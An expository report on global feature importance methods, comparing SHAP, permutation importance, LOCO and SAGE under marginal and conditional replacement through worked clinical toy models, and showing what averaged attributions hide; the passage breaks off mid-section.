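# Marginal and Conditional Feature Importance: What Global Averages of Attribution Hide

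## From one prediction to one number per feature

Feature importance methods measure how much a predictive model, or the outcome it predicts, depends on each of its inputs. A predictive model is a function that takes measurements about one case and returns a number, called the prediction, such as an estimate of a house's price, a day's bicycle rentals or a patient's risk of dying. Each measurement is a feature (statisticians also write "covariate" or "variable"). Researchers normally fit the model to past cases with known outcomes, then judge it by its loss, a measure of the gap between prediction and outcome. The most common loss is squared error.

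A linear model with a handful of features can be understood by reading it, but many models now used on tabular data cannot. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) uses data from a US health survey from the early 1970s, whose organisers later traced which participants had died by 1992. After cleaning, the data covered 14,407 people and 79 features, including age, sex and systolic blood pressure. The paper's model of the risk of death adds up the outputs of 6,765 small decision trees. Each tree can be inspected, but nobody could tell from reading them all how much blood pressure affects the model's predictions.

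We can ask how much a feature matters to a model's prediction for one person or to its behaviour across all 14,407 people. For one person, we might ask how much blood pressure contributed to a woman's predicted risk. The answer is an attribution, a number assigned to one feature for one prediction. For all 14,407 people, the usual answer is a global score, one number per feature for the whole population. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), a study of colorectal cancer prognosis, uses attributions to assess "which features are important for whom" and global scores to compare features across individuals.

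Clinical researchers often report attributions for both the whole cohort and individual patients. The lung cancer study *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* uses the same attributions for both. One chart ranks the features across the cohort, and a separate chart for each patient in the test set runs from the model's average output to that patient's predicted probability.

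Nearly all of this work uses one method, SHAP. The scoping review *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* includes 22 studies that applied an explanation method to their model, and 21 of them used SHAP. Explanations of some kind are close to routine in some fields. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) found them in 64 of 75 studies of intensive-care patients with sepsis.

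### Dividing one prediction among its features

The division is easy for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that if the features are independent, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between this person's value and the average. For example, if blood pressure has a weight of 0.02 per point, a patient whose blood pressure is 20 points above average has an attribution of 0.4 for blood pressure.

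Dividing a prediction among features becomes difficult when the features interact. For example, if high blood pressure raises the predicted risk more in a young patient than in an old one, the contributions of blood pressure and age depend on which we learn first.

The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a rule in game theory for sharing out a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is Lundberg and Lee's name for the attributions that result. For an individual with feature values $x$ and a model with $p$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

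$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of features that leaves out $j$, including the empty set. The quantity $v(S)$ is the prediction we would expect if we knew this individual's values for the features in $S$ and nothing about the rest. To compute it, one holds the features in $S$ at the individual's values, fills in the others with values from the data, and averages the model's output:

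$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{-S})\big].$$

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives this version as the typical one. It fills in the unknown features with values from the whole population, whatever the individual's other features. Lundberg and Lee's definition instead draws those values conditionally on the known features. The two versions are the same when the features are independent.

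The square bracket is therefore the change in the expected prediction when we learn feature $j$ on top of the features in $S$. The fraction in front is a weight. It is the share of all $p!$ orders of revealing the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. There are $|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!$ such orders, because the members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and the features that follow $j$ in $(p-|S|-1)!$ ways. So the Shapley value is the change from learning $j$, averaged over all orders. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one other feature, and 1/3 for the set of both others.

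Lundberg and Lee justify this average with a uniqueness theorem. Among additive attributions, only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the attributions, plus a base value, sum exactly to the prediction. The base value is the average prediction, which one would give knowing nothing about the individual. Missingness means that an absent feature has attribution zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs, its attribution does not fall. The theorem takes $v$ as given, however. It determines how to divide the changes in expected prediction among the features, but not which values should stand in for the features one does not know.

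The formula is also impractical to compute directly, because it uses every subset of the features, and 79 features have more than $10^{23}$ subsets. For models built from decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues developed an algorithm that computes the exact values in polynomial time. The algorithm made it feasible to compute an attribution for every feature of every person in a large data set, which raised the question of what to do with so many numbers.

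### Averaging over the data

The standard answer is to average their sizes. Write $\phi_{ij}$ for the Shapley value of feature $j$ for individual $i$. With $m$ individuals, the global score of feature $j$, as it stands in *φ-Table* (2025), is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\phi_{ij}|.$$

The absolute value is necessary because attributions have signs. High blood pressure raises the predicted risk and low blood pressure lowers it, and if the features are independent, the signed attributions of any feature average exactly zero. Taking absolute values keeps only their size, so a feature can have a large $I_j$ without any stable tendency to raise or lower the prediction.

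Software has made this score the default summary of a model. According to its documentation, SHAP's *bar plot* function takes a table of attributions with one row per individual and one column per feature, and draws a bar for each feature showing the mean absolute value of its column. It shows ten bars by default. If the user passes in a single row, it plots that individual's attributions instead. Published charts in the lifestyle studies show between 6 and 50 features, most often 20, with the highest score at the top.

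*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes most global attribution methods as "a sample average of scores on individual data points". A second group of scores, computed from the model's errors rather than its predictions, are also averages over data points.

### Scores that measure lost accuracy

Permutation importance goes back to Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001. One takes a fitted model and a data set, shuffles the column of a single feature so that each patient has some other patient's blood pressure, and measures the loss again. The column as a whole contains the same values as before. What the shuffle destroys is the link between those values and everything else about the patient, including the outcome. If the loss rises a lot, the model was using the feature. In the notation of Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature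 Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*,

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $L$ the loss, $\tilde X_j$ the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ all the other features, left as they were.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the same idea for any fixed model and prefer the ratio of the two losses to their difference. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that the loss doesn't change. Ratios below 1 can occur, for instance when a model has the direction of a relationship backwards and so predicts better with a random value than with the true one. They also replace Breiman's single random shuffle with an average over all pairs of different individuals, so the estimate doesn't depend on how one shuffle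 turned out.

LOCO, for leave-one-covariate-out, removes the feature more thoroughly. One deletes the column, fits a new model without it, and compares the two models' losses:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

Here $f_{-j}$ is the refitted model. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), where the method first appeared, starts from a single new individual and defines the excess error from not having feature $j$,

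$$\Delta_j = |Y - f_{-j}(X_{-j})| - |Y - f(X)|,$$

and only then takes the mean or the median of $\Delta_j$ over the population. With squared error, the mean version is, up to scaling, a relative of the familiar $R^2$ of regression that does not assume a linear model, as *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) points out.

Shuffling and refitting can rank the same features differently. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest to predict daily rentals in a bicycle-sharing scheme from 12 features recorded on each of 731 days. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records were among the top six features under both methods, but in a different order. The rankings differ because features carry overlapping information. If an outcome equals one feature exactly and a second feature is a slightly noisy copy of the first, a model might rely on the copy. Shuffling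 the copy would then greatly increase the model's error, but deleting it and refitting would not increase the error at all, since the new model would use the original.

The choice between them depends on what one wants to know. Permutation importance describes one fitted model, so this report calls it a measure of model importance. LOCO compares two models, and Fisher and colleagues object that it does not measure how much either relies on the feature. It comes closer to measuring population importance, which is how much a feature could help any model predict the outcome. A doctor deciding whether to order a laboratory test when the other results are already on file needs population importance, while an auditor checking whether a deployed model uses a patient's sex needs model importance.

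### Two markers and a gene variant

A very small model makes it possible to follow all of these scores by hand. Suppose a clinic measures two blood markers, A and B, and tests each patient for a gene variant. Marker A is $x_1$ and marker B is $x_2$; each is +1 when high and −1 when low. The variant is $x_3$, equal to 1 for carriers and 0 for non-carriers. The risk score is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } x_3 = 1,\\ x_2 & \text{if } x_3 = 0.\end{cases}$$

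The score equals marker A for carriers and marker B for non-carriers, and the other marker has no effect. Carrier status, marker A and marker B are independent fair coin flips, so the eight possible kinds of patient are equally common.

Medicine has a similar case. CA19-9 is the standard blood marker for pancreatic cancer, but people without a molecule called the Lewis antigen secrete little or none of it, even with advanced tumours. They lack an enzyme that converts another marker, DUPAN-2, into CA19-9, so DUPAN-2 accumulates in their blood instead. *Clinical Utility of the Combined Use of CA19-9 and DUPAN-2* (Sumiyoshi, Uemura and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of such patients at roughly 5–10%, while a review, *Current Approaches of Pancreatic Cancer Surveillance in High-Risk Individuals*, gives "up to 20%".

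Sumiyoshi and colleagues followed 521 patients after surgery in Hiroshima. Among those with normal CA19-9, five-year survival was 66.0% if DUPAN-2 was also normal and 31.1% if it was high. The review also describes work by Ando and colleagues, who set cut-offs for the two markers according to a person's variants of the genes *FUT2* and *FUT3*. Using the gene test raised the share of stage 1 cancers detected from 49.3% to 62.0%. The toy model keeps only the switch, and leaves out that many Lewis-negative patients have measurable CA19-9 and that DUPAN-2 can rise in anybody.

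Now take a carrier. The first step is to write down the expected prediction for every set of features one might know.

| What we know about the carrier | Expected prediction $v$ |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| marker A | $x_1/2$ |
| marker B | $x_2/2$ |
| the variant | 0 |
| A and B | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ |
| A and the variant | $x_1$ |
| B and the variant | 0 |
| all three | $x_1$ |

In the second row, for example, we know marker A but not the variant. With probability 1/2 the patient is a carrier and the prediction is $x_1$. Otherwise the prediction is marker B, which is unknown and averages zero, so the mean prediction is $x_1/2$. In the seventh row, we know that the patient is a carrier, so the prediction depends on marker A and not marker B. Marker A is unknown, so the mean prediction is zero.

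The second step is to apply the Shapley formula. For marker A, the possible sets of features already known are the empty set, B alone, the variant alone, and B with the variant. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the jumps in the expected prediction when we learn A come from subtracting rows of the table:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{x_1}{2} + \tfrac16\cdot\tfrac{x_1}{2} + \tfrac16\cdot x_1 + \tfrac13\cdot x_1 = \tfrac34 x_1.$$

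Marker B moves the expected prediction only while the variant is still unknown, so two of its four terms are zero:

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{x_2}{2} + \tfrac16\cdot\tfrac{x_2}{2} + \tfrac16\cdot 0 + \tfrac13\cdot 0 = \tfrac14 x_2.$$

For the variant, the sets already known are the empty set, A alone, B alone, and both markers:

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac13\cdot 0 + \tfrac16\cdot\tfrac{x_1}{2} - \tfrac16\cdot\tfrac{x_2}{2} + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{2} = \tfrac14(x_1-x_2).$$

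The base value is zero, and the three attributions add up to $\tfrac34x_1+\tfrac14x_2+\tfrac14x_1-\tfrac14x_2 = x_1$, the carrier's prediction, as local accuracy requires. A carrier with A high and B low has a score of +1, made up of +0.75 for marker A, −0.25 for marker B and +0.5 for the variant. If both markers are high, the score is still +1, but the parts are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The variant's part is 0 because it makes no difference which of two equal markers counts. Marker B cannot change a carrier's score, but its attribution is still a quarter of its value because some orders reveal it before the variant.

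For a non-carrier the markers trade places. Marker A has attribution $\tfrac14x_1$, marker B has $\tfrac34x_2$, and the variant has $\tfrac14(x_2-x_1)$.

The last step is to compute the global score from the absolute attributions. Since the markers are always +1 or −1, the absolute attribution of A is 3/4 for every carrier and 1/4 for every non-carrier. The variant's absolute attribution is 1/2 when the markers disagree and 0 when they agree, and they agree equally often among carriers and non-carriers.

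| Feature | Mean absolute attribution, carriers | Mean absolute attribution, non-carriers | Global score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker A | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Marker B | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Variant | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A bar chart of this model would show A and B exactly level, with the variant half as long.

Permutation importance produces the same tie as Shapley values. Suppose the outcome equals the risk score exactly, so that the model makes no errors, and loss is squared error. (Importance here is the increase in loss, because the ratio form is undefined when the original loss is zero.) Shuffling marker A doesn't change the non-carriers' predictions but reverses the sign for half the carriers. This gives a quarter of all patients a squared error of 4, so the mean loss rises by 1. By symmetry, shuffling marker B also raises it by 1. Shuffling the variant gives half the patients the wrong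 status, and the wrong marker differs from the right one for half of those, so the mean loss again rises by 1.

Under LOCO, the best model without marker A predicts 0 for every carrier. This gives a squared error of 1 for half the patients, so A scores 1/2, and so does B. The best model without the variant predicts the average of the two markers and is off by 1 whenever they disagree, which is half the time, so the variant also scores 1/2. The three methods agree on A and B but differ on the variant, which scores half as much as a marker under SHAP and the same as a marker under the other two.

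Yet no patient's score depends on both markers. A carrier could skip the test for B, and a non-carrier the test for A, without changing the prediction. The chart would show the same two equal bars if every patient's score depended equally on both markers. Averaging hides which marker each patient's score depends on, so the chart can't show which test a patient could skip.

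## Three meanings of "marginal" and "conditional"

The tie between markers A and B came from averaging carriers and non-carriers together. Most importance measures with "conditional" in their names do not separate these two groups. In statistics, a marginal quantity is calculated without regard to the other variables, and a conditional one is calculated for given values of them. Researchers use these two words for three different choices behind an importance score: which people the score averages over, how it replaces a removed feature, and whether a feature is scored alone or by what it adds to the other features.

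### Three choices behind one score

In the sense that matters for the clinic's two markers, a marginal score averages over the whole population, and a conditional score averages over individuals with given covariates, such as carriers. Under LOCO with squared error, marker A scores 1/2 over all patients, but 1 among carriers and 0 among non-carriers. Marker B also scores 1/2 over all patients, but 0 among carriers and 1 among non-carriers.

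"Marginal" and "conditional" can also describe how a feature's value is replaced. Permutation importance uses marginal replacement, so a patient can receive the blood pressure of anyone in the data. Conditional permutation importance, which Strobl and colleagues proposed for random forests in 2008, draws a value that is plausible given the patient's other features. In Ewald and colleagues' formula for permutation importance, only the distribution of the substitute value changes, to $\tilde X_j \sim P(X_j \mid X_{-j})$. The average still runs over everyone, so the result is one number per feature. Because the features in the two-marker model are independent, conditional replacement changes none of its permutation or Shapley scores. One can also apply conditional replacement to a single individual, but these global scores average over the individual results.

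The third choice is whether to judge a feature by itself or by what it adds to the others. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, a doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease, or which of them are still worth measuring when the others are available. Statisticians call these marginal and conditional association. LOCO measures what a feature adds to all the others. LOCI (leave-one-covariate-in) measures how much a model using only that feature improves on a constant prediction.

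The gene variant shows how far LOCI and LOCO can differ. The best prediction from the variant alone is 0 for everybody, so its LOCI is 0. Its LOCO is 1/2, the same as marker A's, although marker A's LOCI is 1/4. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) averages over all the cases in between by applying the Shapley formula to the reduction in loss. Here it gives 3/8 to each marker and 1/4 to the variant. Markers A and B tie under all of these scores.

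The table sorts the main measures by these choices. LOCO and LOCI appear under conditional replacement because, with squared error and the best possible models, refitting without a feature gives the same predictions as averaging the full model's predictions over plausible values of that feature.

| Replacement | Other features already known | One result for everyone | A result for each individual |
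|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | None | Marginal SAGE value function | Partial dependence at the individual's value |
| Marginal | All | Permutation importance | Individual conditional expectation curve |
| Marginal | Averaged over all sets | Marginal SAGE; mean absolute SHAP | Marginal SHAP attribution |
| Conditional | None | LOCI; conditional SAGE value function | Univariate importance |
| Conditional | All | Conditional permutation importance; LOCO | The individual's excess error under LOCO |
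| Conditional | Averaged over all sets | Conditional SAGE; mean absolute conditional SHAP | Conditional SHAP attribution |

The SAGE value function is the reduction in loss from knowing a given set of features, here a single feature. Partial dependence is the average prediction when we set a feature to the same value for everyone. An individual conditional expectation curve traces one person's prediction as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. "Conditional" in its name refers to the choice of person, although the replacement is marginal. Univariate importance is the average outcome among people who share the individual's value of the feature, minus the average over everyone.

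Permutation importance fits its row only in that the model still has the other features. The shuffled values no longer match those features, so the rise in loss does not measure what the feature adds to the information in the others. Ewald and colleagues therefore group permutation importance with the measures of a feature on its own, and even that interpretation requires assumptions about how the features depend on each other.

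### Two correlated features

The features in the two-marker model are independent, so it cannot illustrate the effect of conditional replacement. We instead use the model $f(x) = x_1$ with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation $r$, the outcome equals the prediction, and the loss is squared error. The model does not use $x_2$, even when $x_2$ is strongly correlated with $x_1$.

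Marginal replacement swaps $x_1$ for an independent draw $x_1'$ from the same distribution. The model made no errors before, so the importance is the mean squared error after the swap:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X_1 - X_1')^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(X_1) + \mathrm{Var}(X_1') = 2.$$

The correlation does not enter the calculation, so the answer is 2 whatever $r$ is.

Conditional replacement draws $x_1'$ from the people who share the individual's $x_2$. Among them, $x_1$ is normal with mean $r x_2$ and variance $1 - r^2$. The original and the substitute are independent draws from this distribution, so the importance is $2(1 - r^2)$. This is again 2 at $r = 0$, falls to 0.38 at $r = 0.9$, and approaches 0 as $x_2$ becomes a perfect copy of $x_1$.

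Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the general version for linear models fitted by least squares. With marginal replacement, a feature's importance per individual is twice its squared coefficient times its variance. With conditional replacement, the formula uses the feature's variance given the other features instead. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, extend the link to any model that predicts perfectly. Under squared error, a feature's conditional permutation importance in such a model is twice its total Sobol index, the output variance that remains when all the other features are known.

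LOCO estimates the Sobol index without the factor of two. Without $x_1$, the best model predicts $r x_2$ and has a mean squared error of $1 - r^2$, or 0.19. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026) point out that a theorem in the 2021 journal version of Hooker and Mentch's paper wrongly treated the two scores as equal. They recommend halving the conditional permutation score. Halving doesn't change the ranking of features, but the factor of two matters when comparing numbers from different software packages.

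At $r = 0.9$ the scores are as follows.

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0.38 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0.19 | 0 |
| LOCI | 1 | 0.81 |
| Marginal SAGE | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.595 | 0.405 |

Each row is correct for some purpose. Scrambling $x_1$ would ruin this model's predictions, but a clinic that already has $x_2$ would lose little by not measuring $x_1$. A clinic that could measure only $x_2$ would still predict well. But every entry, including the "conditional" ones, is an average over the whole population.

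### Impossible combinations

When features are correlated, marginal replacement can create cases unlike any in the training data, and the model's output for them depends on how it extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch note that if a model uses sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Borgonovo and colleagues cite shuffled data sets that contain retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born.

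This is harmless when $f(x) = x_1$ is specified exactly, but it causes problems when flexible models are fitted to correlated data, as a simulation by Hooker and Mentch shows. They generated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, with equal weights on the first five features and a correlation of 0.9 between the first two. They then fitted random forests and neural networks to 2,000 cases. On average over 50 repetitions, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three features of equal weight, and often above a feature with a 20% larger weight. For linear models fitted to the same data, the ranking matched the true order.

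A smaller experiment shows why forests go wrong. Hooker and Mentch let the outcome depend on $x_1$ alone and made $x_2$ correlated with $x_1$, so the 200 training points lay along a diagonal band. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many points into the empty corners. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf, and a leaf that reaches into an empty corner contains training cases from one end of the band or the other, depending on where the tree split. The forest's predictions in the corners therefore change with $x_2$. Shuffling makes $x_2$ look important because of these changes, although the forest's dependence on $x_2$ hardly affects predictions for real cases.

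Permutation importance can also mislead for linear models. Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model with interaction terms to data in which $x_2$ was almost an exact copy of $x_1$ and neither was related to the outcome. The fitted model contained $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which nearly cancels on the original data. Shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation, so permutation importance marked both as relevant.

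A dishonest developer can exploit the same weakness. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on a protected feature in realistic cases but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that SHAP's sampling method generates. SHAP's explanations made these models look fair.

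Conditional replacement avoids all this if one can draw from the right distribution, which one normally has to estimate. A common method, close to one that Fisher and colleagues proposed, is to predict the feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues tried it on two uniform features with correlation 0.95 and found that some of the new points still fell outside the possible range. They fix this by converting each feature to a normal (Gaussian) scale before these steps and converting it back afterward, which keeps every new value within the observed range.

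Even a rough conditional sampler can be useful. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that conditional permutation importance correctly goes to zero for a feature that adds no predictive information beyond the other features if either the model or the sampler is accurate. LOCO fits two separate models, whose errors may not cancel. In a linear setting with normally distributed features, the bias of conditional permutation importance for such a feature shrinks as 1/n², where n is the number of training cases, while LOCO's shrinks only as 1/n.

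### Credit for features the model never uses

Conditional permutation importance never credits a feature that the model ignores, because changing that feature doesn't change any prediction, but Shapley values with conditional replacement can credit one. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) demonstrates this with the same model, $f(x) = x_1$, and two features that are always both 0 or both 1. When both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, so the Shapley values divide the difference of 1/2 between the two features. Learning $x_2$ first reveals $x_1$ and moves the expected prediction from 1/2 to 1. Learning $x_2$ after $x_1$ changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_2$ a credit of 1/4, the same as $x_1$. With marginal replacement, $x_2$ gets 0 and $x_1$ gets 1/2.

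Janzing and colleagues do not rest their case on the oddity of this result. They distinguish a patient's real marker from the number that someone enters into the model. Real markers may influence one another or share a cause, but the entered numbers affect the output only through $f$, and changing one of them leaves the others as they were. To learn what an input does to the output, one should therefore set it to the patient's value and draw the remaining inputs from their usual joint distribution, without conditioning. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ marks a value that somebody sets and does not merely observe,

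$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{-S})\big],$$

and the right-hand side is marginal replacement. The argument needs no knowledge of how the real features cause one another. It also reverses the usual reading of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee used the marginal form only to approximate their conditional definition, and Janzing and colleagues hold that the approximation was the right definition all along.

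*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) shows that, for two correlated features, the conditional Shapley value equals the average of two causal analyses, one in which $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and one in which $x_2$ causes $x_1$. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional form is unsound because it treats correlation as causation, whereas the marginal form's extrapolation is a practical problem that better data or better models can reduce. The claim about extrapolation seems too strong when some feature combinations are impossible, since no amount of data on real patients will include a pregnant male.

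One argument for conditional replacement is that it can give credit to a feature the model uses only through a proxy. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, the practice of denying services to certain neighbourhoods, which in the United States often served to exclude people by race. If a lender's model uses neighbourhood but not race, marginal replacement gives race an attribution of zero. Conditional replacement gives race some of the credit, because an applicant's race helps predict their neighbourhood and so the model's output. This makes conditional replacement more useful for detecting indirect discrimination.

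However, a feature's conditional attribution depends on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two independent features, A and B, and the analyst also includes an exact duplicate of B. B and its duplicate then each get half of B's original conditional attribution. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore reach different numbers, and they call the choice of replacement a "catch-22".

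Rozenfeld summarises a compromise that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2020, in which marginal replacement is "true to the model" and conditional replacement is "true to the data". This matches the difference between model importance and population importance, and it resolves most of the disagreement. Anyone measuring model importance should use marginal replacement and check whether the model behaves sensibly on the artificial cases it creates. Anyone asking which measurements carry information about the prediction should use conditional replacement.

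### Error bars for conditional scores

Until recently, the conditional form also lacked reliable confidence intervals. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides them for conditional SAGE applied to the model's own output. The method estimates the joint distribution of the features on one part of the data, computes each individual's contribution to the score on another part, and builds the interval from the spread of those contributions. In simulations with 500 cases and independent features, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of runs.

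Gnasso also compared the marginal and conditional methods on a model that uses $2x_1 + x_3$ and ignores $x_2$, with a correlation of 0.8 between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The true conditional importance of $x_2$ is 1.28, and the conditional method correctly declared it significant in all 60 runs. Its true marginal importance is 0, and the marginal method declared it significant in 5% of runs, the expected rate of false alarms. A small p-value for a conditional Shapley score is therefore not evidence that the model uses the feature.

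The intervals fail when features are nearly copies of each other. At a correlation of 0.9, coverage for the two correlated features fell to 73% and 68%, and larger samples did not fix this. Gnasso recommends scoring such features as a group. The limitation is important because the choice between marginal and conditional replacement matters most when features are strongly correlated.

### Breakfast and blood sugar

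Conditional Shapley values can also mislead about the outcome itself. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simulated population 15% of people have diabetes, and measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast (60 on average), $Y$ is 1 for a person with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. Yet the Shapley values for breakfast come out negative for people who ate a lot, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes.

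The cause is the glucose reading. Suppose two patients both measure 140. If one ate 20 units of carbohydrate, breakfast explains little of the reading and the probability of diabetes is above 99%. If the other ate 100 units, breakfast explains most of it and the probability is about 2%. Among people with the same glucose, more breakfast goes with less diabetes, although the two are unrelated in the population. This is collider bias, which arises from conditioning on a variable, here glucose, that two others both influence.

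The effect can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. In a second simulation, Martin and Haufe predicted diabetes from fasting glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). A high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, and BMI had a positive score when considered alone. Its overall attribution turned negative once the Shapley formula also counted its contribution in the context of the two blood measurements.

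Marginal replacement does not avoid this problem. A good model for the breakfast data has to subtract something for a large breakfast, so an accurate account of the model's inputs will show a negative contribution. Martin and Haufe also tried an existing causal variant of Shapley values that intervenes on the features but explains the model's output, and breakfast still received negative values.

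Whether this importance is spurious depends on what it is used for. Breakfast helps to predict diabetes from a glucose reading, so a clinic deciding what to record should ask about it. But it is a mistake to read the negative attribution as a fact about breakfast and diabetes. Scientists who use attributions to look for risk factors could make this mistake, and the attributions alone would not show the error.

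Martin and Haufe's remedy, causal-context Shapley values, keeps the Shapley weights but changes how the other features enter. The contribution of feature $j$ in the context of a set $S$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X_j, do(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(S)\big].$$

The analyst still observes the feature of interest but sets the context features by intervention. Setting a person's glucose to 140 would reveal nothing about what they ate, so the false link between breakfast and diabetes disappears and breakfast scores 0. The information in the breakfast data contributes to the importance of glucose instead. However, the attributions no longer sum to the prediction, and the analyst must know which variables cause which. Martin and Haufe could use a published causal graph in an experiment on real protein measurements. Most data sets have no such graph, and Martin and Haufe concede that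 obtaining a valid one "often requires expert knowledge".

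## What an average of attributions hides

Suppose a clinic has decided how to replace a missing feature and has a table of correct attributions, with one row per patient and one column per feature. Reducing each column to a global score still loses information.

### Signs that cancel

Signed attributions average zero when the features are independent, which is why the global score uses absolute values. With conditional replacement, they average exactly zero even if the features are correlated. For any set $S$ of features, the expected prediction given those features, averaged over all patients, equals the average prediction. Every bracket in the Shapley formula is a difference between two such expectations, so it averages zero, and so does the attribution.

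Positive and negative contributions can also cancel in scores based on lost accuracy. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl, 2018) splits permutation importance into one contribution per case, which is the average rise in that case's loss when other cases' values replace its own. In its example, a random forest predicted house prices in areas of Boston, and the most important feature was the percentage of lower-status residents, with a score of 32.0. For 18 of the 166 test areas the contribution was negative, so on average the forest predicted their prices better with other areas' values. Without those 18 areas the score rose to 35.3.

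The absolute values in the global score discard the direction of each effect. *φ-Table* demonstrates the problem with a model of the form

$$f(x) = (x_1^2 - 1) + x_2.$$

If both features are independent and standard normal, the attributions are the two terms of the sum. Their mean absolute values are 0.97 for $x_1$ and 0.80 for $x_2$, so a bar chart ranks $x_1$ first. A higher $x_2$ always raises the prediction, whereas $x_1$ raises it at both extremes and lowers it in the middle, and the best straight-line fit to its effect has a slope of zero.

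Real features can behave like this. Fletcher, Chanti‐Ketterl and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the importance of life exposure factors on memory performance*, fitted a tree-based model to the memory scores of 2,245 older adults in California. Middling amounts of sleep raised the predicted score and the longest nights lowered it. The length of the bar for sleep in a global importance chart doesn't show which amounts raise the score and which lower it.

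One response is to report direction separately. *φ-Table* adds the coefficients of a linear regression of the model's output on the top-ranked features, and a measure of how well that regression reproduces the output. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) studies models that score text by how much people would prefer it. It reports four numbers per feature, which measure the size of the attributions, their direction, how sensitive the output is to the feature's value, and how the feature ranks against the others within each case.

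A direction column would not help with the gene variant in the two-marker model. The variant's attribution averages zero among carriers and among non-carriers, so the attribution is uncorrelated with carrier status, even though the variant changes the prediction for half of the patients.

### Rare large effects and common small ones

A mean also mixes how large an effect is with how many people have it. Suppose a risk score adds 10 points for a condition that 1% of people have, and the model has no interactions. By the rule for linear models, the attribution is 9.9 for people with the condition and −0.1 for everyone else. The mean absolute attribution is 0.01 × 9.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.198.

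Suppose another feature adds 0.396 points and half of the population has it. Its attribution is 0.198 for people who have it and −0.198 for the rest, so its global score is also 0.198. The two bars are the same length, but for a person with the rare condition, that condition's attribution is 50 times as large in magnitude as the common feature's.

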